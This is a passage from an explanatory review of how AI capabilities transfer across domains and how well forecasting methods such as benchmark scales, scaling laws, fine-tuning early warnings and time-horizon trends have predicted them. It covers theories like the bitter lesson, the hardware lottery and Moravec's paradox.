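Both methods improved mathematics, science and planning. Imitation made the model worse at programming and following instructions, while reinforcement improved programming and did not harm instruction following. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available models with strong mathematics scores. Most had not improved at other tasks, and those trained by reinforcement did better than those trained by imitation. The researchers suggest that reinforcement preserves other skills because it changes the model less, and their measurements of the model's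 internal states and output probabilities support this.

Part of such gains may come from learning how to present an answer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false theorems. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13 to 55 percent after imitation training and to 65 percent after reinforcement learning. But its initial score was low largely because it did not format its answers as the grading software required. The jump in the planning score in the table above may have a similar cause, since the untrained model scored only 10.7.

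Imitation may also be less harmful when the model copies its own work. *ROSS* (2026) reports tests in which a model retrained on its own successful mathematics attempts became better at programming and following instructions. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the training solutions came from a larger model.

Some apparent transfer may come from skills the model already had. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement on ordinary chat requests, with another model grading the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as reinforcement on mathematics problems. Chat requests can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, so it is probable that the model had learned it from its original training text and that almost any reinforcement made it use that knowledge more reliably. But rewarding only checkable answers did much less for open-ended writing.

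The experiments disagree about which skills improve through training on other subjects. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four subjects raised mathematics scores, while logic and puzzle skills barely changed with training on anything else. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found mathematics the hardest skill to improve by training on other subjects. Training on database queries lowered the mathematics result by 4 points, although training on mathematics helped with everything else. That study compares statistically guaranteed minimum scores, which may explain some of the difference.

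The effect of mathematics training on programming is not settled either. Huan and colleagues measured a gain of 11 points, but the survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on mathematics alone improved performance on logic puzzles by 13 percent and made programming performance 3 percent worse.

Experiments with games and visual puzzles in *Gym-V* (2026) suggest why training on one task can make a model worse at another. The model may learn a default strategy that works in the training task and then use it where it is wrong. For example, a model trained on a game about crossing a frozen lake became worse at the number puzzle 2048. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found something similar in mathematics. Models trained with fixed reference material scored below the starting model on a search benchmark,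 while one trained to learn from material by itself gained 1.7 points.

Transfer to closely related work is easier to produce. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, Moonshot AI's programming model, on 1,700 software tasks. It improved by 4.7 to 20 points on six other benchmarks. On one whose tasks take hours, it completed five of 20 tasks instead of one. The researchers think the model mostly learned "a way of finishing work", because it already had most of the knowledge it needed.

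This makes it more plausible that Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills came partly from training in programming, as Anthropic says, since breaking into a network also takes many steps on a computer. The gold-level olympiad results of 2025 followed deliberate work on mathematics, so they can be explained without transfer.

Limited transfer could also help explain why AI abilities sometimes improve in an unexpected order. Cotra found in August 2026 that mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while logistics was roughly on schedule. Developers may have put more effort into mathematics, where software can check many answers automatically, but that effort would have produced such a gap only if much of the gain stayed within mathematics and similar tasks.

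## Theoretical explanations of why specialists are surprised

Specialists have repeatedly missed the largest changes in their own fields, despite knowing the history of their tasks better than anyone. Researchers have offered four explanations. Two of them, Sutton's "bitter lesson" and the argument from missing complements, mainly address surprises about where advances came from. Moravec's paradox addresses surprises about the order in which tasks were solved, and the argument from thresholds in measurement addresses surprises about the pace of progress. Moravec published his explanation in 1988, so he did not fit it to the later successes of deep networks.

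### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. He observed that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it nearly triples during a three-year project and grows about a thousandfold in twenty years. Over three years, adding expert knowledge is often the better use of a researcher's time.

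Sutton also argues that adding expert knowledge takes time away from general methods and makes a system more complicated and harder to scale up. In his account, progress then levels off until somebody succeeds with search or learning on a much larger scale.

His first example is chess, where the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Search and learning from self-play brought similar success in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest sponsored by the American government in the 1970s, hidden Markov models beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

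By 2009 those same hidden Markov models were part of the specialists' carefully engineered recogniser, and the newcomers were using neural networks. So a general method brought in by newcomers can become the established expertise a few decades later. A forecaster who accepts Sutton's argument should expect the decisive method to come from people with less invested in a field's accumulated knowledge, but can't tell from the argument when it will come or which general method it will be.

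The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that human expertise had only moved elsewhere. His main example was the convolutional network, whose designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. That assumption greatly reduces how much the network has to learn. A layer that turns a 16-by-16-pixel picture into a map of the same size has 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights if every output has its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional layer that reuses the same weights for every 5-by-5 patch has 25.

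The inventors of these networks thought of them as having expertise built in. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) called their architecture "highly constrained and specifically designed for the task". Sutton acknowledges convolution, but his statement that modern vision networks use "only" this notion and certain kinds of invariance understates how much expertise those ideas contain.

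Brooks also counts labelled data as human knowledge. He mentions a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red. Engineers could build in a stage that recovers an object's true colour under different lighting, or pay people to label enough examples for the network to learn to do the same. Brooks thinks the second option takes just as much human knowledge. ImageNet's hand-checked labels fit his description well.

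The Vision Transformer, which has little of convolution's structure, gave Sutton's supporters a good answer the following year. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded from its results that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model's design before training. But according to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), other researchers later brought convolutional networks to a similar accuracy by retraining them with modern procedures. Another team successfully trained a transformer without an enormous dataset, partly by having it learn from the outputs of a convolutional network with 84 million weights. The transformer may have acquired some of convolution's assumptions from that network.

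Newer work also supports Brooks. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language-based models can replace designs made for tables, molecules, time series and other structured data, and found no general replacement. Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry had each tried text alone, found it insufficient, and added a separate component for the structure. One team removed the language model from three well-known time-series forecasting systems, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. One person selected the papers for the review, so its overall conclusion is less reliable than the individual experiments.

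In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the standard transformer suits every kind of text equally well. They used training to find shapes for the simple nonlinear functions inside a transformer, froze these shapes, and trained new models from scratch with them. The new models reused only 128 numbers from the earlier training, but they beat the standard design on all seven datasets of prose, code and mathematics. Shapes tuned on prose also worked reasonably well for mathematics, but shapes tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on prose and code.

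All of these models were small, with 40 to 120 million weights, and the advantage may disappear in larger ones. The experiment is also less of a problem for Sutton than it looks, because he wanted researchers to build methods that find good structure by themselves, and here computation found it. Although the result counts against using one design for everything, it is consistent with leaving the design to computation.

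*The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) suggests a limit to the bitter lesson. FIL stands for "feedback information loop", and the paper proposes building in expert knowledge where feedback on an attempt is slow. A program can play millions of games of Go because it learns the result of each one quickly. When every trial is slow, a system can't make up for missing knowledge by trying more often, and cheaper chips help less.

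A narrower version of Sutton's claim is therefore well supported. Learned features replaced hand-designed ones in speech, vision and translation, and specialists whose main contribution is a hand-designed feature should expect it to be replaced too as data and computation grow. There is much less evidence that built-in structure stops mattering altogether.

The argument also assumes that specialists underrate computation, which is no longer true of the leading AI companies. Timothy Lee, writing in Understanding AI, worries about specialists overrating it. He argues that if the benefits of scale run out, the field will need people stubborn enough to try something else, as Hinton was before 2012.

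### Missing complements and the hardware lottery

A method can need several things at once, such as data, fast chips and the right training tricks, and achieve almost nothing until it has all of them. Before then, specialists can't easily tell it from a bad method, so they may drop both.

Researchers can make this mistake without being prejudiced. Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 50 percent chance of being sound. A sound method passes a test 80 percent of the time if everything it needs is in place, and otherwise always fails. An unsound method always fails. If the method fails and the researcher is sure that everything was in place, that chance falls to 17 percent. If there was only a 10 percent chance that everything was in place, the chance that the method is sound falls only to 48 percent.

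Repeated failures make the difference larger. After three failed tests, the confident researcher's estimate is below 1 percent, while a researcher who allows that all three tests may have lacked the same ingredient should still estimate 47 percent. Specialists who had watched neural networks fail since the 1960s could therefore have reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption about what the tests had shown.

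On this view, methods that a field has abandoned should sometimes revive quickly, and the trigger should often come from outside the field, because its members have stopped looking for one. The standard example is AlexNet, which combined a neural network with a large dataset and graphics chips.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) focuses on one complement, hardware. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argues that neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but ordinary processors had to move data to and from memory through a single narrow channel, which made large matrix multiplications slow.

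Engineers built parallel computers in the 1980s, but designed many for programs that manipulate logical statements, the dominant approach to AI at the time. The favoured programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited that approach and made neural networks cumbersome to write. A few chips made for neural networks appeared in the 1990s, but they had no consumer market, and every improvement required a new custom chip.

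Computer games had already funded the development of graphics chips, which made neural networks much cheaper to train. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Hooker reports, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The hardware lottery also complicates the bitter lesson, because the general methods that have scaled best may be the ones that suit the available chips. Other methods could then have scaled as well on different chips. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects and the relations between an object's parts better than convolution does. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very inefficiently on the chips that now dominate AI. Nobody knows whether it would have become important on suitable hardware.

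Supporters of any abandoned method can use explanations of this kind to defend it, by claiming that it lacks only the right chip or enough data. Most of them will probably be wrong. Such claims seem more plausible than they are because people remember the methods that revived.

Defenders of the specialists can reply that some researchers identified in advance what was missing. Hooker cites essays from the early 1980s arguing that neural networks needed massive parallelism, which graphics chips later supplied. That was a real prediction, but anyone who acted on it immediately would have waited about thirty years for results.

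Researchers have a worse record of identifying the other missing ingredients. The Toronto group relied on pretraining in 2009, but this step soon proved to matter little, so even the people who revived neural networks were wrong about part of what had been missing. Forecasters can use this argument to justify giving less weight to old failures, but not to identify which old method is likely to succeed.

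### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for up to a billion years, so these skills are highly developed and feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it seems difficult only because people are still bad at it.

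If he is right, how hard tasks feel to people is a poor guide to the order in which machines will master them. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

Erdil's general claim is weaker than the popular version of the paradox. He writes that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for machines. In the popular version, the correlation is negative, so tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI. Only the popular version would let someone forecast the next capability by looking for the tasks people find hardest.

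In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the popular version of the paradox rests on a biased selection of tasks. It leaves out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, because nobody finds them interesting. It also leaves out tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or deciphering ancient scripts, because researchers mostly avoid them.

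This effect can produce the paradox even when human and machine difficulty are unrelated. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. If we leave out the 200 that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other.

Narayanan also offers computer vision as a counterexample. Moravec's supporters used to cite it as a hard problem, but stopped when deep learning began making rapid progress on it around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book.

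A list of tasks written before the outcomes were known avoids the selection problem, and the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers contains one. Respondents expected AI to fold laundry long before it excelled at contest mathematics, but mathematics came first. Cotra's predictions for 2026 show a similar pattern. These results are better evidence for Moravec's paradox than the usual anecdotes. They also show that researchers in 2016 did not apply the paradox, although it was almost thirty years old.

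Another possible explanation for much of the same evidence is that AI progresses fastest where it gets quick, accurate feedback. Narayanan suggests that AI has trouble with legal reasoning partly because nobody can check millions of legal arguments as quickly and accurately as software can check chess games. If so, AI should learn mathematics early because software can check many answers, and housework late because every attempt takes time. Angry Birds can help test this explanation against Moravec's because people find the game easy and software can score it instantly. AI had still not beaten the best human players by February 2023, which fits Moravec's explanation better. But few laboratories had much reason to work on the game, so lack of effort may explain the delay.

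Overly optimistic forecasts provide another test. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had been right about neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the number of radiologists in the United States has grown since then. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* gives their average salary in 2025 as $571,000.

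Hinton was clearly wrong about the need to train radiologists, but he may have been less wrong about what machines could do. The head of New York City's public hospital system told a conference in 2026 that AI was better than people at spotting breast cancer, and that it could replace many radiologists if regulators allowed it. He has a financial interest in saying so, because replacing radiologists would save him money. Still, Moravec's paradox explains little here, because reading scans is a perceptual task and machines seem to have learned much of it. Hinton's advice failed because the number of radiologists a country needs also depends on rules, demand and the rest of a radiologist's work.

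Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 imaging technicians. Despite the article's title, this shortage isn't evidence about Hinton's forecast, because technicians operate the scanners and his forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images.

Self-driving cars fit the paradox better, because driving requires perception and movement and most adults can learn it. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it did not. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan writes that self-driving cars and trucks are now in use and that the cars are already much safer than human drivers. Moravec's paradox was a good reason to expect a delay, but not to expect the problem to remain unsolved.

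Household robots are further behind. Folding laundry was one of the tasks that the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected too soon. In his essay, Narayanan still treats robots that fold clothes and load the dishwasher as a question for the future. He warns against taking comfort from this delay, because a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as the one in vision.

### Thresholds in measurement

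Many tasks count as done only if every step is right. Suppose a system attempts a ten-step task, gets each step right independently with probability p, and can't repair mistakes. It completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰. The table also shows a task with 100 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
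| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

When a system's accuracy on single steps rises gradually from 80 to 99 percent, someone who tests it only on complete 100-step tasks sees no success at first and then a sudden one. Specialists often track performance on complete tasks because it is closer to what users need.

The same arithmetic may partly explain the delay in self-driving cars. A car that handles 99.9 percent of junctions safely would safely complete about 95 percent of trips with 50 junctions. That is enough for an impressive demonstration, but a service that fails on about one trip in twenty would be unacceptable.

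Researchers disagree about whether they can predict the abilities of larger language models from smaller ones. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. If they are right, trend extrapolation will fail for the abilities that would surprise people most.

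In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied that emergence might be a "mirage" created by the choice of score. Suppose a model has to calculate a ten-digit number. A strict score gives credit only if all ten digits are right, which produces a curve like the one for ten-step tasks. A score that counts correct digits rises smoothly on the same answers. They argued that the model improves gradually and the sudden jump comes from the strict score.

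Both sides can be right about the same model. Its accuracy on single steps may improve smoothly, but a program with one wrong line may still be useless, so the jump in useful results is real. For a forecaster, it matters whether the smooth measure was available beforehand. A model that gets each step right 50 percent of the time completes about one in a thousand ten-step tasks. At 63 percent, it completes about one in a hundred. Both models would most likely score zero on a test of 50 such tasks, and a forecaster who saw only those scores would miss the improvement.

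Later work suggests that some jumps remain even when performance is scored differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes evidence that some training runs can acquire an ability while others don't, depending on their random starting weights. The average over many runs may then rise gradually with model size because a growing share of them succeed, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it.

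*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) answers Schaeffer more directly. It studies an artificial retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty. A transformer with fewer layers can't solve the task, however one scores the answers. This refutes the claim that emergence is always a product of scoring, but it doesn't show that the abilities Wei and colleagues described arise in the same way. A real threshold can also be predictable, since anyone who knows how many layers the task needs can say in advance which models will fail.

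The weakest part of the threshold argument is its assumption that steps are independent. One mistake may make another more likely, and a system that checks its work can correct some of its mistakes. Checking can itself produce a jump in performance. If a model with 90 percent accuracy per step learns to catch and correct half of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 95 percent, and its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 35 to 60 percent.

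Thresholds also explain only part of the surprise on the MATH benchmark, where the best score rose from 6.9 to 50.3 percent. If every problem took ten independent steps, accuracy per step would have had to rise from about 77 to 93 percent. The threshold made the improvement look larger, but errors per step would still have fallen by more than two thirds. That reduction had to come from Minerva's extra training and its vote among many attempts.

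### Which arguments could be shown false

The threshold argument is the easiest to test. Researchers can measure a model's accuracy on single steps, count the steps in a longer task, and calculate the expected success rate before testing the model on that task. If the prediction is far off, the simple formula doesn't hold for that task. Some methods for predicting emergent abilities start from this idea.

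Moravec's paradox can be tested by ranking a broad list of tasks by how hard they are for people before machines attempt them. The popular version would fail if difficulty for people and difficulty for machines were unrelated, and Erdil's version would fail if the two had a strong positive correlation. Without such a list, supporters can stop citing each task as an example once machines master it, as happened with vision.

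The bitter lesson includes no date by which general methods should overtake specialised ones, so while a specialised design is ahead, a supporter can always say that computation has not grown enough yet. People also disagree about what counts as a general method, since Sutton accepts convolution as one and Brooks treats it as expert design. The argument becomes testable once someone names a task, the rival designs, and a range of data and computation to try them on. If the design with more built-in knowledge kept its lead through several tenfold increases in data and computation, Sutton would be wrong about that task. Rezaee ends by proposing a related controlled experiment, which would measure how far language models still fall short of designs with built-in structure.

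The argument from missing complements fits almost any outcome, because its supporters can say that a failed method lacked something and that a successful one has since gained it. The argument can be tested only when they name the missing part in advance and somebody supplies it. Such a test is rarely practical for hardware. Hooker concedes that it is hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different chips, and she estimates that developing a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years. Few companies would spend that much to test a method that most specialists have given up on.

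## Methods for predicting the next capability, and how they have scored

Researchers can draw a curve through almost any set of past results, so a forecasting method deserves credit only for results it had not seen. The easiest test hides some models at random and predicts their scores from the others. It is harder to fit the method on weak models and predict strong ones, and harder still to publish the prediction before the strong models exist. Few methods have faced that last test. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, by its own account, under the researchers' direction.)

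### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is informative only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero on it, and a year or two later the strong ones all score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. It assumes that

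score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Software adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Take an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3. With the paper's capability estimates, GPT-4 (1.60) would score 23 percent on it, OpenAI's later model o1 (2.28) 70 percent, and GPT-5 (2.65) 88 percent.

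Ho and colleagues tested whether the scale also predicts METR's time horizons, which were not used to build it. They fitted a line on about 60 percent of the models that METR had measured and used it to predict the rest. The predictions accounted for 85 percent of the variation, compared with 75 percent when they used only GPQA, a benchmark of science questions. On the fitted line, a capability of 1.60 corresponds to a time horizon of just under four minutes, and 2.65 to about three hours. But they chose the models to predict at random rather than by date, so the result shows that the two measures of capability agree, not that either can predict next year's models.

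Ho and colleagues also tested the scale over time by extending the trend from September 2024. This would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because developers had just introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They chose that date as the worst case for their method, so the small error is fairly encouraging. Their forecast extends the newer trend to October 2028 and gives a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with a range from under 3 weeks to 30 weeks.

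The team also built an alarm for sudden accelerations. It compares the slope of the trend before and after a possible break. In simulated data it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also went off in 38 percent of the simulations without any acceleration. If a real acceleration were under way in 20 of 100 periods and the alarm caught all of them, it would also go off falsely in about 30 of the other 80, so only 40 percent of its alarms would be right. On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm.

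A single score is better suited to forecasting pace than order. It leaves out each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's models, for example, did better than predicted on repairing software and worse on a benchmark with images. The scale does rank benchmarks by difficulty, which is a kind of forecast of the order in which models will succeed on them. But Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores on them are close to zero. A forecaster who relied on it would expect success on these benchmarks too late.

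### Predicting across families of models

Developers often train a family of models in several sizes using the same recipe. A forecaster can extend the trend within a family, but most families have only three to five models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to combine 77 models from 21 families.

The researchers started with the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks and looked for a few underlying numbers that could reconstruct the whole table. Three numbers captured about 97 percent of the variation, and the first, roughly a model's general ability, captured almost 80 percent. Within each model family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation, though families differed in how much ability they got from the same computation. The researchers could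 therefore use the three numbers as a common measure of size across families and fit an S-shaped curve relating them to performance on any harder task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and used them to predict how 30 stronger ones would perform. The tasks included two kinds of arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, all of which earlier research had listed as emergent. The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from training computation alone. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion weights, a kind of test few others have done. By their own assessment, the curves still predicted performance well.

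They also predicted how well models would handle tasks with many steps, using two benchmarks. This evidence is thinner because the strongest models, held back to test the predictions, were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other. Programming skill was an important predictor on both.

Ruan and colleagues could also predict the gains that stronger models would get from writing out their reasoning and from voting among several answers, the techniques that Minerva had combined on MATH. A forecaster in 2021 could not have made that prediction, because the curves require results from models that already use the techniques.

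The method has a similar limit when predicting abilities. It estimates a model's score on a hard task from that model's scores on easier ones, so someone must first train the model or guess how capable it will be. Some weaker models must also score at least slightly above chance on the hard task, because otherwise there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Detecting an ability before it appears

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case, in which every existing model still does no better than chance. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to succeed at a task earlier in its development than a model that sees only a few examples in its input, and earlier still with more training examples.

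Their measure of a model's development is its loss L, the penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability, which falls as the model improves. Accuracy on the task stays flat until the loss drops below a point E, then rises:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the accuracy of guessing, and A is the slope after the bend. The team fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted a curve to the position of the bend:

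E(D) = k × (log D)^a + c

They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a model's input. Suppose the bend lies at a loss of 2.20 with 8,000 examples, 2.05 with 1,000 and 1.95 with 250. Plotted against log D, these invented points lie on a straight line, and the line reaches about 1.67 at five examples. They would then forecast that an ordinary model will begin to succeed at the task when its loss falls below 1.67.

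The team fitted the curves on versions of a model with 3 billion weights and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted bend was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the most developed versions one by one to see how early the method would work. The last column of the table assumes the computation used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, as it has in recent years.

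| Task | Computation at the real bend, compared with the best model used for the forecast | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

The GSM8K figure is slightly overstated, because a forecast made later, with better models, narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues compare their fourfold lead with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI achieved for abilities that had already begun to appear. At the same growth rate, a thousandfold lead corresponds to more than four years.

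They made one forecast for a task that Meta's Llama 2 models could not yet do, solving the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. All three sizes scored practically zero. The method predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion weights and a later model trained on different data would not be a fair test.

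An evaluator could use fine-tuning as an early warning of a known danger, such as writing malicious software, if there are examples to train on. Fine-tuning cannot warn of an ability that nobody has thought of, because someone has to choose the task and collect the examples.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) measured how far such forecasts reach. Models trained with less computation were used to predict the success rate of the one trained with the most. The predictions were reliable only if at least one of these models had used about a hundredth or more of that model's computation. The error then levelled off at around 10 percent of the true value. Predicting whether any of 10,000 attempts would succeed required a model with about a thirtieth of the computation, and those forecasts were still much less accurate.

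The training that developers add after general training makes forecasting harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) says that forecasts of task performance are considerably noisier than forecasts of loss, and that later training can make models with similar computation differ widely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) proposes one formula to cover both general training and reinforcement learning. The paper tested it by predicting the results for each model size from those for the other sizes, but the largest model had only 680 million weights, less than half as many as GPT-2.

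It is still unclear whether any of these methods will make sudden jumps in ability predictable. Overall performance has improved steadily, but individual abilities have sometimes jumped. For example, models of the same size became much better at adding large numbers when users told them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and how much prediction methods could improve.

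### Task lengths in different fields

A time horizon is easier to interpret than a capability score, because it is a length of time. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task depends on how long the task takes a skilled person:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon at 50 percent success, and β averages about 0.6 on METR's own software tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 percent success would be only 12 minutes, so a forecast of the horizon has to specify the success rate.

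METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this formula to nine existing benchmarks and a different calculation to Tesla's self-driving software. The table shows where the best systems stood in the first half of 2025.

| Field | Horizon at 50 percent success | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
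| Operating a computer by its screen or through web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

When horizons in two fields double at the same rate, the field that is behind stays behind by the same amount of time. If its horizon is one-fiftieth as long and both double every four months, it is 5.6 doublings behind, or nearly two years. When the doubling times differ, the lag changes. Growing from two minutes to eight hours takes about eight doublings, which is less than three years at four months each but 13 years at 20 months each. A forecaster who applied the software trend to driving would therefore predict an eight-hour horizon about a decade too early.

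METR did not know whether fields with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, and computer use has since provided a partial test. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* cited computer use as an example of how much horizons vary. It reported that people solved about 73 percent of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best systems solved a little over 40 percent. By the end of 2025 the best system had reached the human score, though on a partly changed set of tasks, so computer use did not stagnate.

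The formula fails where longer tasks aren't harder. A question about an hour-long video may depend on a few scenes, so a model can answer it almost as easily as one about a short clip. METR also found that the price of freelance programming jobs did not predict whether a model could do them.

METR estimated many of the human times without timing anyone, and for some benchmarks it had only a total score and had to assume the usual β. It also suspects that researchers tend to create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make AI progress look faster across a collection of benchmarks than it is in general. Paid work such as management and nursing hardly appears in the benchmarks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also warns that an eight-hour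 horizon refers to what a newcomer, such as an outside contractor, could do in that time, not someone who already knows the job.

### A cyber trend that did not hold

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures time horizons, using self-contained cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

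Revising the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 raises the horizon's predicted growth from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold over one year, and from eightfold to 34-fold over two. Even the faster trend was too slow. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed at 80 percent of 16-minute tasks. Six months of growth from there gives 27 minutes on the slower trend and 39 on the faster. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on every attempt at all six of the tasks that take an expert more than eight hours.

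That comparison is rough, since Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line and six tasks are a small sample. AISI has timed few experts on these long tasks, and its longest task takes 12 hours, so it can't tell whether the new models could complete much longer ones. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments). Without this limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

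AISI had checked how much its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend looked stable. But this check can only show whether a single existing model has distorted the trend, not whether future models will depart from it.

AISI never presented its curve as a prediction, and says it is too early to tell whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend. METR's trend for software changed much less. AISI calculates that the METR trend's doubling time since late 2024 was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it.

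A model can also improve after its first evaluation. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated industrial attack, but a later version succeeded in three of ten attempts. Its product name did not change, so outsiders could not tell from the name that it was worth testing again.

### AI systems as forecasters of science

The Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates that AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters on general questions, but scientific advances appear to be harder for them to predict. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into more than 17,000 questions. They asked six models whether an advance would happen, which method would achieve it and when it would appear.

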